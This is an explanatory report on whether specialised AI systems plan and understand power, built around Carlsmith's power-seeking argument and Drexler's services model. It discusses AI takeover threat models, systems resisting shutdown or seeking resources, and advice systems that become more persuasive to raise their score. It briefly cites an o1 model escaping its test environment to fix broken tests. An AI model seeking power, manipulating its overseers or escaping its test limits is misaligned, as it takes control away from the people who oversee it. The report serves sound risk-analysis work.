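# Whether narrowly trained AI systems avoid broad planning and strategic awareness

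## What narrow training, planning and strategic awareness mean

A specialised AI system, or specialist, is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go, transcribing speech or forecasting the weather. General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, take on requests about almost anything. Some researchers who study the long-term risks of AI expect specialists to work without much planning and without any picture of the world beyond the task. Others think that hard tasks and current training methods will lead specialists to develop both anyway, especially because many of today's specialists are general models with further training.

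The disagreement matters because of a well-known argument that advanced AI could take power away from people. Power here means anything that helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of goals, such as money, computing resources, or control over one's own off switch. A system that pursues an objective by planning, and can work out how power would help, has a reason to seek power almost whatever the objective is. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't apply to a system that doesn't plan, or that plans with a model of the world too small to include anything like power.

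In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, revised 2024), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the argument six premises. They are that (1) by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems of a certain dangerous type; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars in damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith first put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

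Carlsmith's case rests partly on a contrast with ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively work against the cleanup. A faulty AI system that doesn't tend to seek power can also do great harm, but it won't resist when people step in, so he finds it hard to see why they would fail to contain it.

Philosophers still dispute the argument, including steps that don't concern specialists. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power might help an agent reach its goals but denies that the agent will therefore seek it. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires agents that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power, and Thorstad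 thinks the leading arguments fail to show that such agents are likely. His objection concerns the goals of planning systems and doesn't address whether specialists plan at all, or how broadly.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith calls the dangerous type of system an APS system, for advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military and business strategy, hacking and persuasion. This standard is deliberately lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", and a specialized system could meet it. For example, a system that was superb at biology and poor at everything else might still be able to design a new virus.

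Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's example is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, who has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes and picks actions whose outcomes she rates highly. He doesn't require any particular algorithm. A system counts if its internal workings are close enough to this for observers to predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. It needn't plan all the time, have long-term goals, or act on the world beyond answering questions. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't count, because none of them uses a model to pursue the outcomes it causes.

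A planner has strategic awareness if the models it uses to make plans are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith offers two test questions: what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? The models that a strategically aware planner uses to make plans would also let it answer these questions about as well as a person can.

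The three aren't fully independent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that any system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy must be able to model power accurately. That seems right for those fields, since they are largely about power. It is less obvious for engineering or most of science, where specialists look most useful.

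### Planning that ends at the board

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion five games to nil, plans in about as plain a sense as a machine can. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain how it picks a move. The program receives the position as a 19 × 19 image. A "policy network" gives each legal move a probability, and a "value network" estimates who will win from a given position. A search then explores possible continuations. At each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the highest total of

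*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is the average result so far of the lines that went through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that the policy network gives a high probability, also tries moves it has explored little, and increasingly favours moves that have led to good results. When it reaches a new position at the edge of the tree, it scores that position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it explored most.

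AlphaGo has all the ingredients of agentic planning: a model of what moves lead to, an objective (winning), and a way of choosing moves by comparing outcomes. But its model contains only positions on a Go board, so its search cannot include outcomes such as gaining more processors or being unplugged. Carlsmith therefore counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner without strategic awareness.

He also counts MuZero as a planner, and it was not given the rules of its games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to build its own model of each game. One part of the network turns what is on the screen or board into an internal state. Another uses that state and a candidate move to predict the next internal state and the reward. A third uses the internal state to predict promising moves and the final result.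 MuZero then searches through these predicted states, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. It matched AlphaZero, a similar program that had the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set new records for the average and median score across 57 Atari games.

Training pushed MuZero's model to accurately predict only the reward, the choice of move and the expected result. Its internal state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or hold enough information to reconstruct the board. So training didn't push the model to represent anything outside the game, and it allowed the model to leave out parts of the game that don't affect the score. In a task where computing power or people's decisions did affect the score, the same method might produce a much broader model.

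Good play alone doesn't show that a system plans. Silver and colleagues found that one of AlphaGo's policy networks, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that runs 100,000 simulations per move. MuZero also did well in Atari games with its search cut to a single simulation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Carlsmith can't tell whether AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the game StarCraft, does so by representing their long-term consequences.

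### Knowledge without planning

Language models raise the opposite problem, because a model trained on a large share of the internet can write a sensible paragraph in reply to either of Carlsmith's test questions. Carlsmith doesn't consider this enough. He wrote that even if a system like GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had suitably sophisticated models of the world, it would have to use them in making its own plans.

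Merely writing out a plan doesn't count as planning either. In a later essay, from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith gives the example of a language model asked for a business plan. The plan may be decent, but the model doesn't choose its words by predicting their effects and comparing them with the effects of alternatives. He distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that results from planning, and notes that people, too, often act without planning even though they can plan.

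The GPT-3 example is out of date. In the same essay, Carlsmith says that existing AI agents plan and act on their plans, at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider plans that involve seizing power.

### Strategic and situational awareness

Much of the literature uses a related term, situational awareness, for what a model knows about itself. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set three conditions for it. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, recognise which of these stages it is in, and have self-locating knowledge, meaning that it applies what it knows to itself. They compare a model that lacks self-locating knowledge to a man who knows facts about Brad Pitt but doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt.

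None of these terms implies consciousness. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, stress that researchers can test for situational awareness through behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* describes a simple test in which a model is told to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A reply in German is evidence that the model applies the label "AI" to itself, but not that it plans anything.

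Writers sometimes use "situational awareness" and "strategic awareness" interchangeably. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) uses situational awareness where Carlsmith uses strategic awareness, though she warns that her claims are not identical to his premises. The two are easy to confuse because both of Carlsmith's test questions concern the system itself, one its computing power and the other its off switch. But a system can have one without the other. A planner for military logistics might represent very well what control of a port would bring, without representing the fact that it is a computer program. A chatbot might correctly identify itself as an AI being tested but make no plans with that information.

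### How developers train these systems

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. A language model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a general base model.

Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as computer code or medical questions. This is the usual way to turn a general model into a specialized one. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that efforts to improve AI increasingly go into "post-training", which includes fine-tuning.

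In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. A reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes the well-scored behaviour more likely. AlphaGo learned through both imitation and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The new version beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games.

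A probe is a small classifier that reads some fact from a trained network's internal activity, such as whether a given square on a board is occupied. Researchers train the probe on activity recorded over many inputs. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains that information in a readable form. But the network may not use the information, and Carlsmith's definition depends on whether it does.

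### Four things people call "narrow"

The "narrow" in "narrow AI" can describe the training objective, the training data, the range of tasks the system can do, or the range of inputs it receives in use. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

Next-word prediction is about as narrow as a training objective gets, because a single number measures how well the model predicts. But the training data may cover nearly everything people write about, and a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict such text well.

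A system trained on narrow data can also have broad abilities if it was trained on broader data first. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-3 became fairly general by predicting text, and that developers then fine-tuned it on specific tasks such as coding. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuning data would mistake the result for a narrow system.

A program that only transcribes speech has a narrow range of tasks, even though its recordings might come from a courtroom, a family quarrel or a lecture on bank fraud. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, even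 models above this threshold fall outside the category if they specialise in something like transcription, weather forecasting or gaming and lack broader abilities.

A system can have broad abilities even if it receives only a narrow range of inputs. A bank might install a general language model on its help page, where it receives little except questions about lost cards. The model keeps its other abilities, and a customer who typed something unusual might well elicit them. Carlsmith raises the related possibility of a broadly competent system that does strategically aware planning only on some narrow set of inputs.

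He also complains that the phrase "narrow AI" mixes up what a system can *learn* with what it can *do*. MuZero's learning method works on sixty different games, but a network trained with it on chess plays only chess.

AlphaGo is narrow in all four senses, which makes it a clear example of planning without strategic awareness but a poor guide to what happens inside a coding assistant built on a language model.

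## The case that specialised systems need little planning or strategic awareness

Some researchers expect most useful AI systems to lack planning, strategic awareness or both, because the work people want to automate consists mostly of separate tasks, few of which seem to require both planning and a broad understanding of the world. AlphaGo, for example, plans but has no information about power. Carlsmith is ultimately worried about power-seeking AI, but he sets out much of the opposing case himself, drawing heavily on an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher.

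### Why an automated economy might do without both traits

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate science, engineering, strategy and other skills that bring power, and asks whether this requires systems that plan and have strategic awareness. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting people's responses don't seem to require either, at least at the level machines had reached when he wrote in 2021. Perhaps the same is true of most valuable tasks, or even all of them.

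Specialisation also improves performance. Factories gain by giving each worker one job, and Garfinkel points out that an iPhone's flashlight, camera and speakers are all worse than the best dedicated ones. Developers can probably tailor an AI system to its task much more closely than an employer can tailor a person, and a system with one job may have less use for plans or for a model of the wider world.

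If planning and strategic awareness make a system risky, developers have a reason to build systems without them, although Carlsmith notes that not all developers will be equally cautious. The two traits might also give a system moral status, so that its own interests would count. Developers who would rather not face that question have another reason to leave the traits out.

One item on the list is weaker evidence now than it was in 2021. Carlsmith observed then that AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and took this as a possible clue to what the economy would want later. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a sharp increase in the deployment of AI agents during 2025 and says their autonomy is also rising. If the systems in use are a clue to later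 demand, they now suggest that the economy will want planning, at least in general-purpose systems.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that because humans do X using Y, AI systems that do X will need Y. His impression is that such claims have a poor track record. In 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 and AlphaStar did any high-level planning, though one might have expected writing complex code or playing StarCraft to require it. Self-driving cars managed with little grasp of what is going on in the world, though one might have expected driving to require a good one. The same reasoning applied to squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter, would credit them with more foresight than they may have.

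This track record is an impression, not a count of past predictions. It also concerns what tasks *require*. A system can write some code without planning, but a better one may still plan because planning helps. The track record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that hard tasks need planning, but only weak evidence that the systems which do those tasks best will not plan.

### A narrow planner is a different thing from a non-planner

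Later in the same report, Carlsmith makes a separate argument for specialisation: even a system that plans and understands power is safer if its skills are narrow. A system that is brilliant at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy seems much less dangerous than one that is good at everything, and about as useful for curing cancer.

The reasoning is that people can more easily predict and correct a less capable system. Such a system would also find power harder to get, keep and use, so it would have more reason to cooperate and make do with what people give it. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes narrow planners safe. One that excelled at hacking could copy itself onto many computers, and one that excelled at manipulating people could swing an election.

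The claim that specialised systems lack skills outside their specialty needs different evidence from the claim that they lack planning and strategic awareness. If testers find that a chemistry model can't hack, they have learned that it would be a weak adversary, but not whether it plans or what it knows about its own situation. Much of the public enthusiasm for narrow AI would remain even if only the claim about skills were true, but this report's question depends on the claim about planning and awareness.

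Carlsmith also lists reasons why people might prefer general systems even if they perform somewhat worse. Employers value chief executives and personal assistants who can take on any task. A factory owner doesn't want to buy new robots each time the product changes. Carlsmith uses the iPhone as an example for this side too, since people carry one instead of a separate flashlight, camera and microphone.

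### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the fullest version of the case. Drexler proposes viewing AI systems in terms of the services they provide to people, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured advanced AI as a single mind with goals. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, is a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, until together they can perform any task, including creating new services.

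Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in text, returns text and is then finished. Money, extra computers and protection from shutdown don't improve its translations, and Drexler argues that pursuing them would make such a service worse. He expects the organisations that use AI services to pursue these things eagerly, so he doesn't think power-seeking would disappear from the world.

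Drexler argues that building many specialised systems at superhuman speed does not require a very general agent, because AI development is itself a set of tasks. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which is made up of such tasks. Researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs and training algorithms. Separate tools can propose designs, train them and test the results, while people specify what they want and judge what they get.

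The resulting translator doesn't need to contain any of this machinery or keep learning after its developers release it. In Drexler's model, the technology as a whole can improve very fast without any one system improving itself or having all the abilities.

#### Why optimisation might keep a system narrow

Drexler argues that pushing harder on training can make a system less dangerous, contrary to a common assumption. Making a thing very good at one job takes away what it would need for others, which is why a competitive racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. In the same way, he says, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route. Unneeded abilities use computation, so training that penalises computation use will remove them.

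He applies this to planning as well. Working out an elaborate scheme takes computation, as well as information and modelling ability that a lean system may not have. Developers could set the penalty for computation well above its market price to remove anything the task doesn't need.

Drexler's argument requires an objective that is limited in space, time and scope, and that penalises both the system's resource use and its side effects. He would not expect the same protection from an autonomous corporation that maximised profit without constraint, and says that broad understanding used for that purpose could create enormous risks.

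Systems are also limited by the information they receive. If a fact is missing from both a system's training and its later inputs, the system can learn it only by inference, and some facts can't be inferred. Drexler gives the example that no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

#### What a translator knows

In Drexler's account, specialised systems can still have broad knowledge. Translating as well as a person takes some grasp of human motives, sport, cultural references and technical subjects, and he expects strong incentives to give translation systems more of this knowledge. Google had already trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, with no more parameters than a network for a single pair and at nearly the same quality. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar activity inside the network, whatever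 their language.

Drexler argues that training for translation directs all this knowledge to translating. Like a chatbot that can answer Carlsmith's test questions, a translator may know a lot about power without using that knowledge to plan. So for tasks like translation, the argument depends on the system not planning about the world rather than on it lacking knowledge. Drexler says it is an open question how many other tasks are like translation.

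Running a company or an army looks very different. Here he distinguishes fast tactical decisions, which competition may well push people to hand to machines, from strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed. A system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead suggest excellent options, and he expects senior people to keep making the choice. Carlsmith is less confident, because the delay caused by slow human decision-makers matters more as everything around them speeds up.

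General language models have since complicated this picture, because one model can translate, summarise and write code. Drexler still expects specialisation. The line under a June 2025 essay he lists in *AI Prospects* says that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. Another of his essays, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, says current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Their abilities come from training for performance on tasks, whereas animals' drives come from a long history in which those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls this refusal to reason from living things to machines a cornerstone of his outlook, and it is similar to Carlsmith's remark about track records.

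But the later essay makes a weaker claim than the translation example does. It accepts that a system may be very good at planning, and denies only that the system has goals of its own. A system that plans only when someone gives it a task is still an agentic planner. Whether it is also dangerous depends on the task and how the system carries it out.

### The 2026 case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the field should stop aiming at general intelligence, which they say even humans don't have. They think it should aim instead at systems that can quickly learn to beat humans at any particular useful task. They don't mention power-seeking as a reason to specialise.

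Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. An algorithm does well by suiting its problem, and a system with limited resources can devote less to each task as the number of tasks grows. They also cite negative transfer, where training on several tasks makes a network worse because the tasks compete for its capacity or pull its weights in different directions. Many large "general" models already send each query to a specialised part of the network, which they count as support for their view. They expect a system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry to be worse at protein structures than a specialist such as AlphaFold.

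The theorem supports less than it first appears to, because it covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to find. The jobs people pay for have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic and everyday facts. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Only experiments can show whether specialising or training on several tasks works better for a given job.

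One argument is that planning in arbitrary environments quickly becomes intractable in the worst case, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. An agent that handles only certain environments, goals and actions can avoid this by exploiting their structure. This is a reason to expect specialists to plan with small models, as AlphaGo does, and small models may well leave out power over people.

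Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialised systems, but they want those systems to plan. They recommend world models because these let a system simulate what would happen and choose accordingly. They also want systems to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data before specialising. A specialist built this way would have had broad training and would plan. The paper therefore supports the claim that specialisation is beneficial, but its preferred way of producing specialists is hard to reconcile with the claim that they will lack both planning and strategic awareness.

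### Tool AI, and the reverse design

Others want narrow systems because they consider them safer. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2023, revised 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that the danger comes from combining all three, and that people should build systems with only one or two. A driverless car, for example, is autonomous and intelligent but not general. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he recommends developing many such forms of AI, as long as they remain tools under human control.

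This idea is now fairly mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists limits on autonomy, generality or intelligence among its research directions, and gives a superhuman self-driving car as an example of a system with a low risk of escaping control, because it isn't general. Carlsmith discusses the same example. As he understands it, self-driving cars do plan, by combining route-finding like a map application's with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road, but neither model is broad enough to represent what gaining power would bring. He says he hasn't investigated the matter, but if he is right, the car is safe in this respect because its models are narrow, even though it plans.

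*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals. It would help human researchers and could also act as a guardrail against the agents that other people build anyway. If this works, a system could have a detailed model of the whole world, including its own off switch, without any tendency to act on it, so broad knowledge isn't the problem. Scientist AI resembles Drexler's translator in that respect, though it would cover all of science.

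A system that only explains and predicts may perform worse than one that runs experiments and asks questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a follow-up to the proposal, addresses this concern by separating the part that predicts from the part that acts. Surrounding software can search databases and gather information under explicit rules that people can audit. The predictor uses records of past tool use to learn what the tools are likely to return, but it doesn't learn from the consequences of its own predictions. The paper leaves the design of a full agent of this kind to later work.

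### What has to be true of the training

These proposals make different assumptions about how developers build specialised systems. Drexler's argument from optimisation assumes that training penalises unneeded abilities. That is plausible for a small network that engineers train from scratch and that must run with little compute. It is much less plausible when a company fine-tunes a general base model, because the model already has broad abilities and the extra training may do nothing to remove them.

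Drexler's argument from missing information likewise holds only if the information is missing from *all* the training, including pretraining. A general base model fine-tuned on chemistry doesn't meet that condition. Drexler can still rely on his claim about task focus, but only if specialised training determines how the system uses its knowledge, including on inputs unlike those in the specialised data.

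The type of feedback used in training also matters. The follow-up paper on Scientist AI says that its analysis stops applying if developers train the predictor by letting it interact with the world and scoring what happens afterwards. Such training selects for outputs that bring about rewarded consequences, which the design is meant to prevent. Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates much the same pressure. The case for expecting no planning is therefore far stronger for a specialist that learned from labelled examples than for one that learned from the long-run results of its actions, even if both do the same job.

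*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, reaches a similar conclusion from practical experience. It attributes the safety of narrow tools largely to the conditions under which people build them, including bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. It recommends that public agencies use a narrow tool wherever they can build one, but concedes that they often can't, because the data don't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high.

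### How much the critics grant

Few critics deny that specialised systems without broad planning or strategic awareness are possible. Carlsmith accepts that many tasks may need neither trait. He expects any systems that have both to exist alongside a wide variety of systems that lack one or both, some of which may help control the dangerous ones. He also accepts that a set of simpler systems could together do a chief executive's long-term planning, though the combined system would then be a planner. He disagrees about how useful systems without these traits would be, because much of what people want from AI seems to him to benefit from planning and an understanding of the wider world. He says it would be a substantial comfort to learn otherwise.

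Drexler also concedes that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he warns that abundant AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build and give bad actors more tools.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent, and gives Scientist AI as an example. But it predicts that the pressure to save on human oversight will push developers towards autonomy, and that the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents.

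## The case that narrow objectives do not keep planning and broad knowledge out

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planning and strategic awareness even in systems whose tasks don't obviously require them. The two traits are useful, the cheapest way to build a capable system may produce them, and they may appear as unintended by-products. He says all three create "incentives" to build such systems, and illustrates this unusual sense of the word with an example. If people will pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

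### Usefulness

Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of planning, which is a very general way of bringing about a chosen outcome. He thinks it helps most in complex, unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error. A company that launches a product once has to work out beforehand what each option would lead to, whereas a program that can attempt a task a million times can keep whatever worked. Many smaller jobs within a project like a product launch need the same kind of planning, such as gathering information, dealing with the people involved and allocating resources.

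He links strategic awareness to a basic understanding of what is going on, which helps a system deal with people and notice ways to reach its objective. Businesses, armies and political parties seek power, so a system that plans for them needs to represent how power works.

Even a system that only answers questions might plan which data to gather or which line of reasoning to pursue. Carlsmith counts this as agentic planning. But a system can plan how to use its own computing time without any model of people or power, so this part of the argument gives much more reason to expect planning than strategic awareness.

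The writer Gwern Branwen goes further in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised). A "tool AI" only supplies information for people to act on, like a map application suggesting a route, while an "agent AI" acts on its own. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools even at working things out, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from.

A system that chooses which points to have labelled can need far fewer labels than one that receives them at random. Suppose it must find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", to within an error of ε. With randomly chosen points, the number of labels it needs is proportional to 1/ε. If it can choose the points, it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time, which halves the range, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error of 1%, that means about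 seven labels instead of roughly a hundred.

Branwen also gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. A large collection of random arm movements might contain no successful grips, so a system that only studies the collection would have nothing to imitate. A system that can move the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and improve.

A more abstract argument is that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Branwen adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

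However, much of what the essay counts as action falls well short of planning. Its examples include attention mechanisms, which let a network give more weight to some parts of its input, and software that adjusts the settings of a training run. Many of these actions also happen during development. If a reinforcement learning program designs an image classifier, the finished classifier still only classifies images. Language models are also a difficulty for the argument, because they acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text that they had no part in choosing. Branwen calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. The argument is therefore most convincing for jobs that involve controlling something, and much less convincing for transcription.

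Drexler's services model also replies to the argument from usefulness. He sees little practical reason to build one self-improving agent with every ability, because customers care about the quality, reliability and cost of a service, and no single service needs them all. But Carlsmith points out that many of these arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, and his own argument requires neither. An agent that runs one factory for one year would be enough for it, and Drexler's model includes agents with limited tasks.

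### The cheapest route to a specialist

Some tasks may need neither broad planning nor strategic awareness, but developers may find it most efficient to automate them with a system that has both. Carlsmith observes that training a separate system for each task requires a lot of data on each, which may not exist for most useful tasks. Nobody can collect a million examples of railway networks, or of chief executives' careers, and train a system on the outcomes. It may be more efficient to build a system that can learn new tasks from very little data, and then fine-tune it.

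In 2021 he imagined that developers might do this by training planning agents together in simulated environments, or through something like evolution, until the agents had a broad picture of how the world works. He saw a hint of the same pattern in GPT-3's training. Developers have since built many specialized systems from general models, but they trained those general models mainly to predict text. This route therefore gives systems broad knowledge more reliably than it gives them the ability to plan.

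Broad knowledge is hard to keep out of an AI system. Carlsmith says that training on large amounts of internet text seems ill suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. People write online about computing power, money, AI companies and how to shut down a program, and a model learns from this text unless developers filter it out.

Drexler accepts that creating general learning ability may require open-ended, humanlike learning, but he denies that the final product must contain everything learned along the way. Developers could use a broad system to produce compact ones that keep the skill they want but lack the information and goals that would make them dangerous. He notes that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience.

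This shows that developers have another option, but they may not use it. When a company's general model already does the job, leaving it as it is takes less work than making a narrow one. The company might still make a narrow one to save on running costs, or because a regulator or customer insists.

### By-products of sophistication

Carlsmith's last reason is that planning and strategic awareness might develop without anyone intending it. For example, training a system to predict text could lead it to plan internally, and its designers might be unable to tell. He thinks this is more likely the more useful planning is, so this reason partly depends on the argument from usefulness.

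A system might also infer strategically important facts from information that looks harmless. For example, a program that schedules repairs in a data centre might use the pattern of outages to work out which machines it runs on.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* suggests that consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by their predicted consequences, may be a default outcome of "optimizing anything hard enough". Carlsmith attributes the undated article to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its main example is evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and only preserves genes that led to reproduction in the past, but it eventually produced humans, who do have foresight. Training might likewise produce planners if the range of possible systems is wide enough and planners are among the best performers.

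Planning alone wouldn't make a narrowly trained system strategically aware. Arbital describes a chess program as a consequentialist over a narrow domain, whereas people connect domains. For example, a person can make a good move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to pay for a car to fetch milk from the supermarket. A system that reasoned across domains like this would begin to plan about the real world.

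According to the Arbital article, attempts to leave planning out may also only move it elsewhere. People may ask a question-answering system to write plans, and a system that imitates a human planner must represent the planning internally. The article describes such attempts as harder than they look, but not as bound to fail.

A newer page, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, states more bluntly that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 is a general language model, so the incident is relevant to specialized systems made from such models and is little evidence about a small network trained from scratch to classify proteins.

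Evolution is also weaker evidence than it seems. The natural selection that produced humans also produced grasses and bacteria, which reproduce very well without planning. Strong optimisation therefore doesn't always lead to planning, and the environment seems to matter a great deal. The Pong-playing program in Arbital's own example may just repeat what worked before, which is good enough as long as the game stays the same. Planning becomes valuable when conditions change and repeating old behaviour no longer works.

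Drexler argues the opposite, that optimisation removes abilities a system doesn't need, so optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If planning improves a system's score enough to justify the extra computation, training will favour it, and if it doesn't, training that penalises computation will tend to remove it. The disagreement is therefore largely about which tasks planning helps with, and how broad the plans have to be.

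Drexler also suggests that, under the right training pressures, a system that can call on an efficient outside tool won't develop the same ability internally, and that people can see when it uses the tool. Developers could apply this to planning by giving a specialist system a separate planner and monitoring its use.

### A company run by specialists

Specialized systems can also plan together even if none of them plans alone. Carlsmith illustrates this with a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

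None of these systems needs to have the goal of achieving high earnings by legal means. But together they can predict what plans lead to, compare plans by a set standard and carry out the best one, which is what agentic planning requires. AlphaGo's parts work together in a similar way, since the network that evaluates positions doesn't choose moves by itself. The company also needs strategic awareness, because it can't forecast earnings well without considering what control over a supplier or a market would bring. Carlsmith stresses that the company deliberately designed the group to plan.

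Drexler recommends something similar for engineering. In his design, one part of the system discusses the project with people, another turns their wishes into technical specifications, and others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. He objects to treating such a group as a single agent. A client can consult one component without the others, or ask a competitor to criticise its output, and components that work as fixed functions can't negotiate with each other. But he also says that linked services could develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents.

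These safeguards work best when the components are different. Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. If a company builds all four systems from the same general base model, each will start with the same broad knowledge, and they may share blind spots.

#### What a person in the loop changes

Dividing the work also lets people do some of it. A lawyer could take over the legal check, or a manager could approve each plan before the fourth system assigns any tasks. The group would then depend on human judgement, and a person could stop it at that step. But Carlsmith notes that it may not matter whether a human or a machine does this work if the work doesn't meaningfully constrain what the group does.

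The advice itself may also put pressure on the person. Suppose a system offers advice that a manager accepts with probability *p*, and following it produces a benefit *V*. If developers train the system on the results it achieves, its expected score is *p* × *V* (assuming rejected advice produces nothing), so it can raise its score by becoming more persuasive. Drexler proposes scoring the advice only on what would happen if the manager accepted it. The score is then *V*, which being more persuasive does not increase. He warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

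#### Why speed works against it

Branwen uses a rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, to explain why companies will want to remove the person. If the human step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, and machines come to do everything else *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast.

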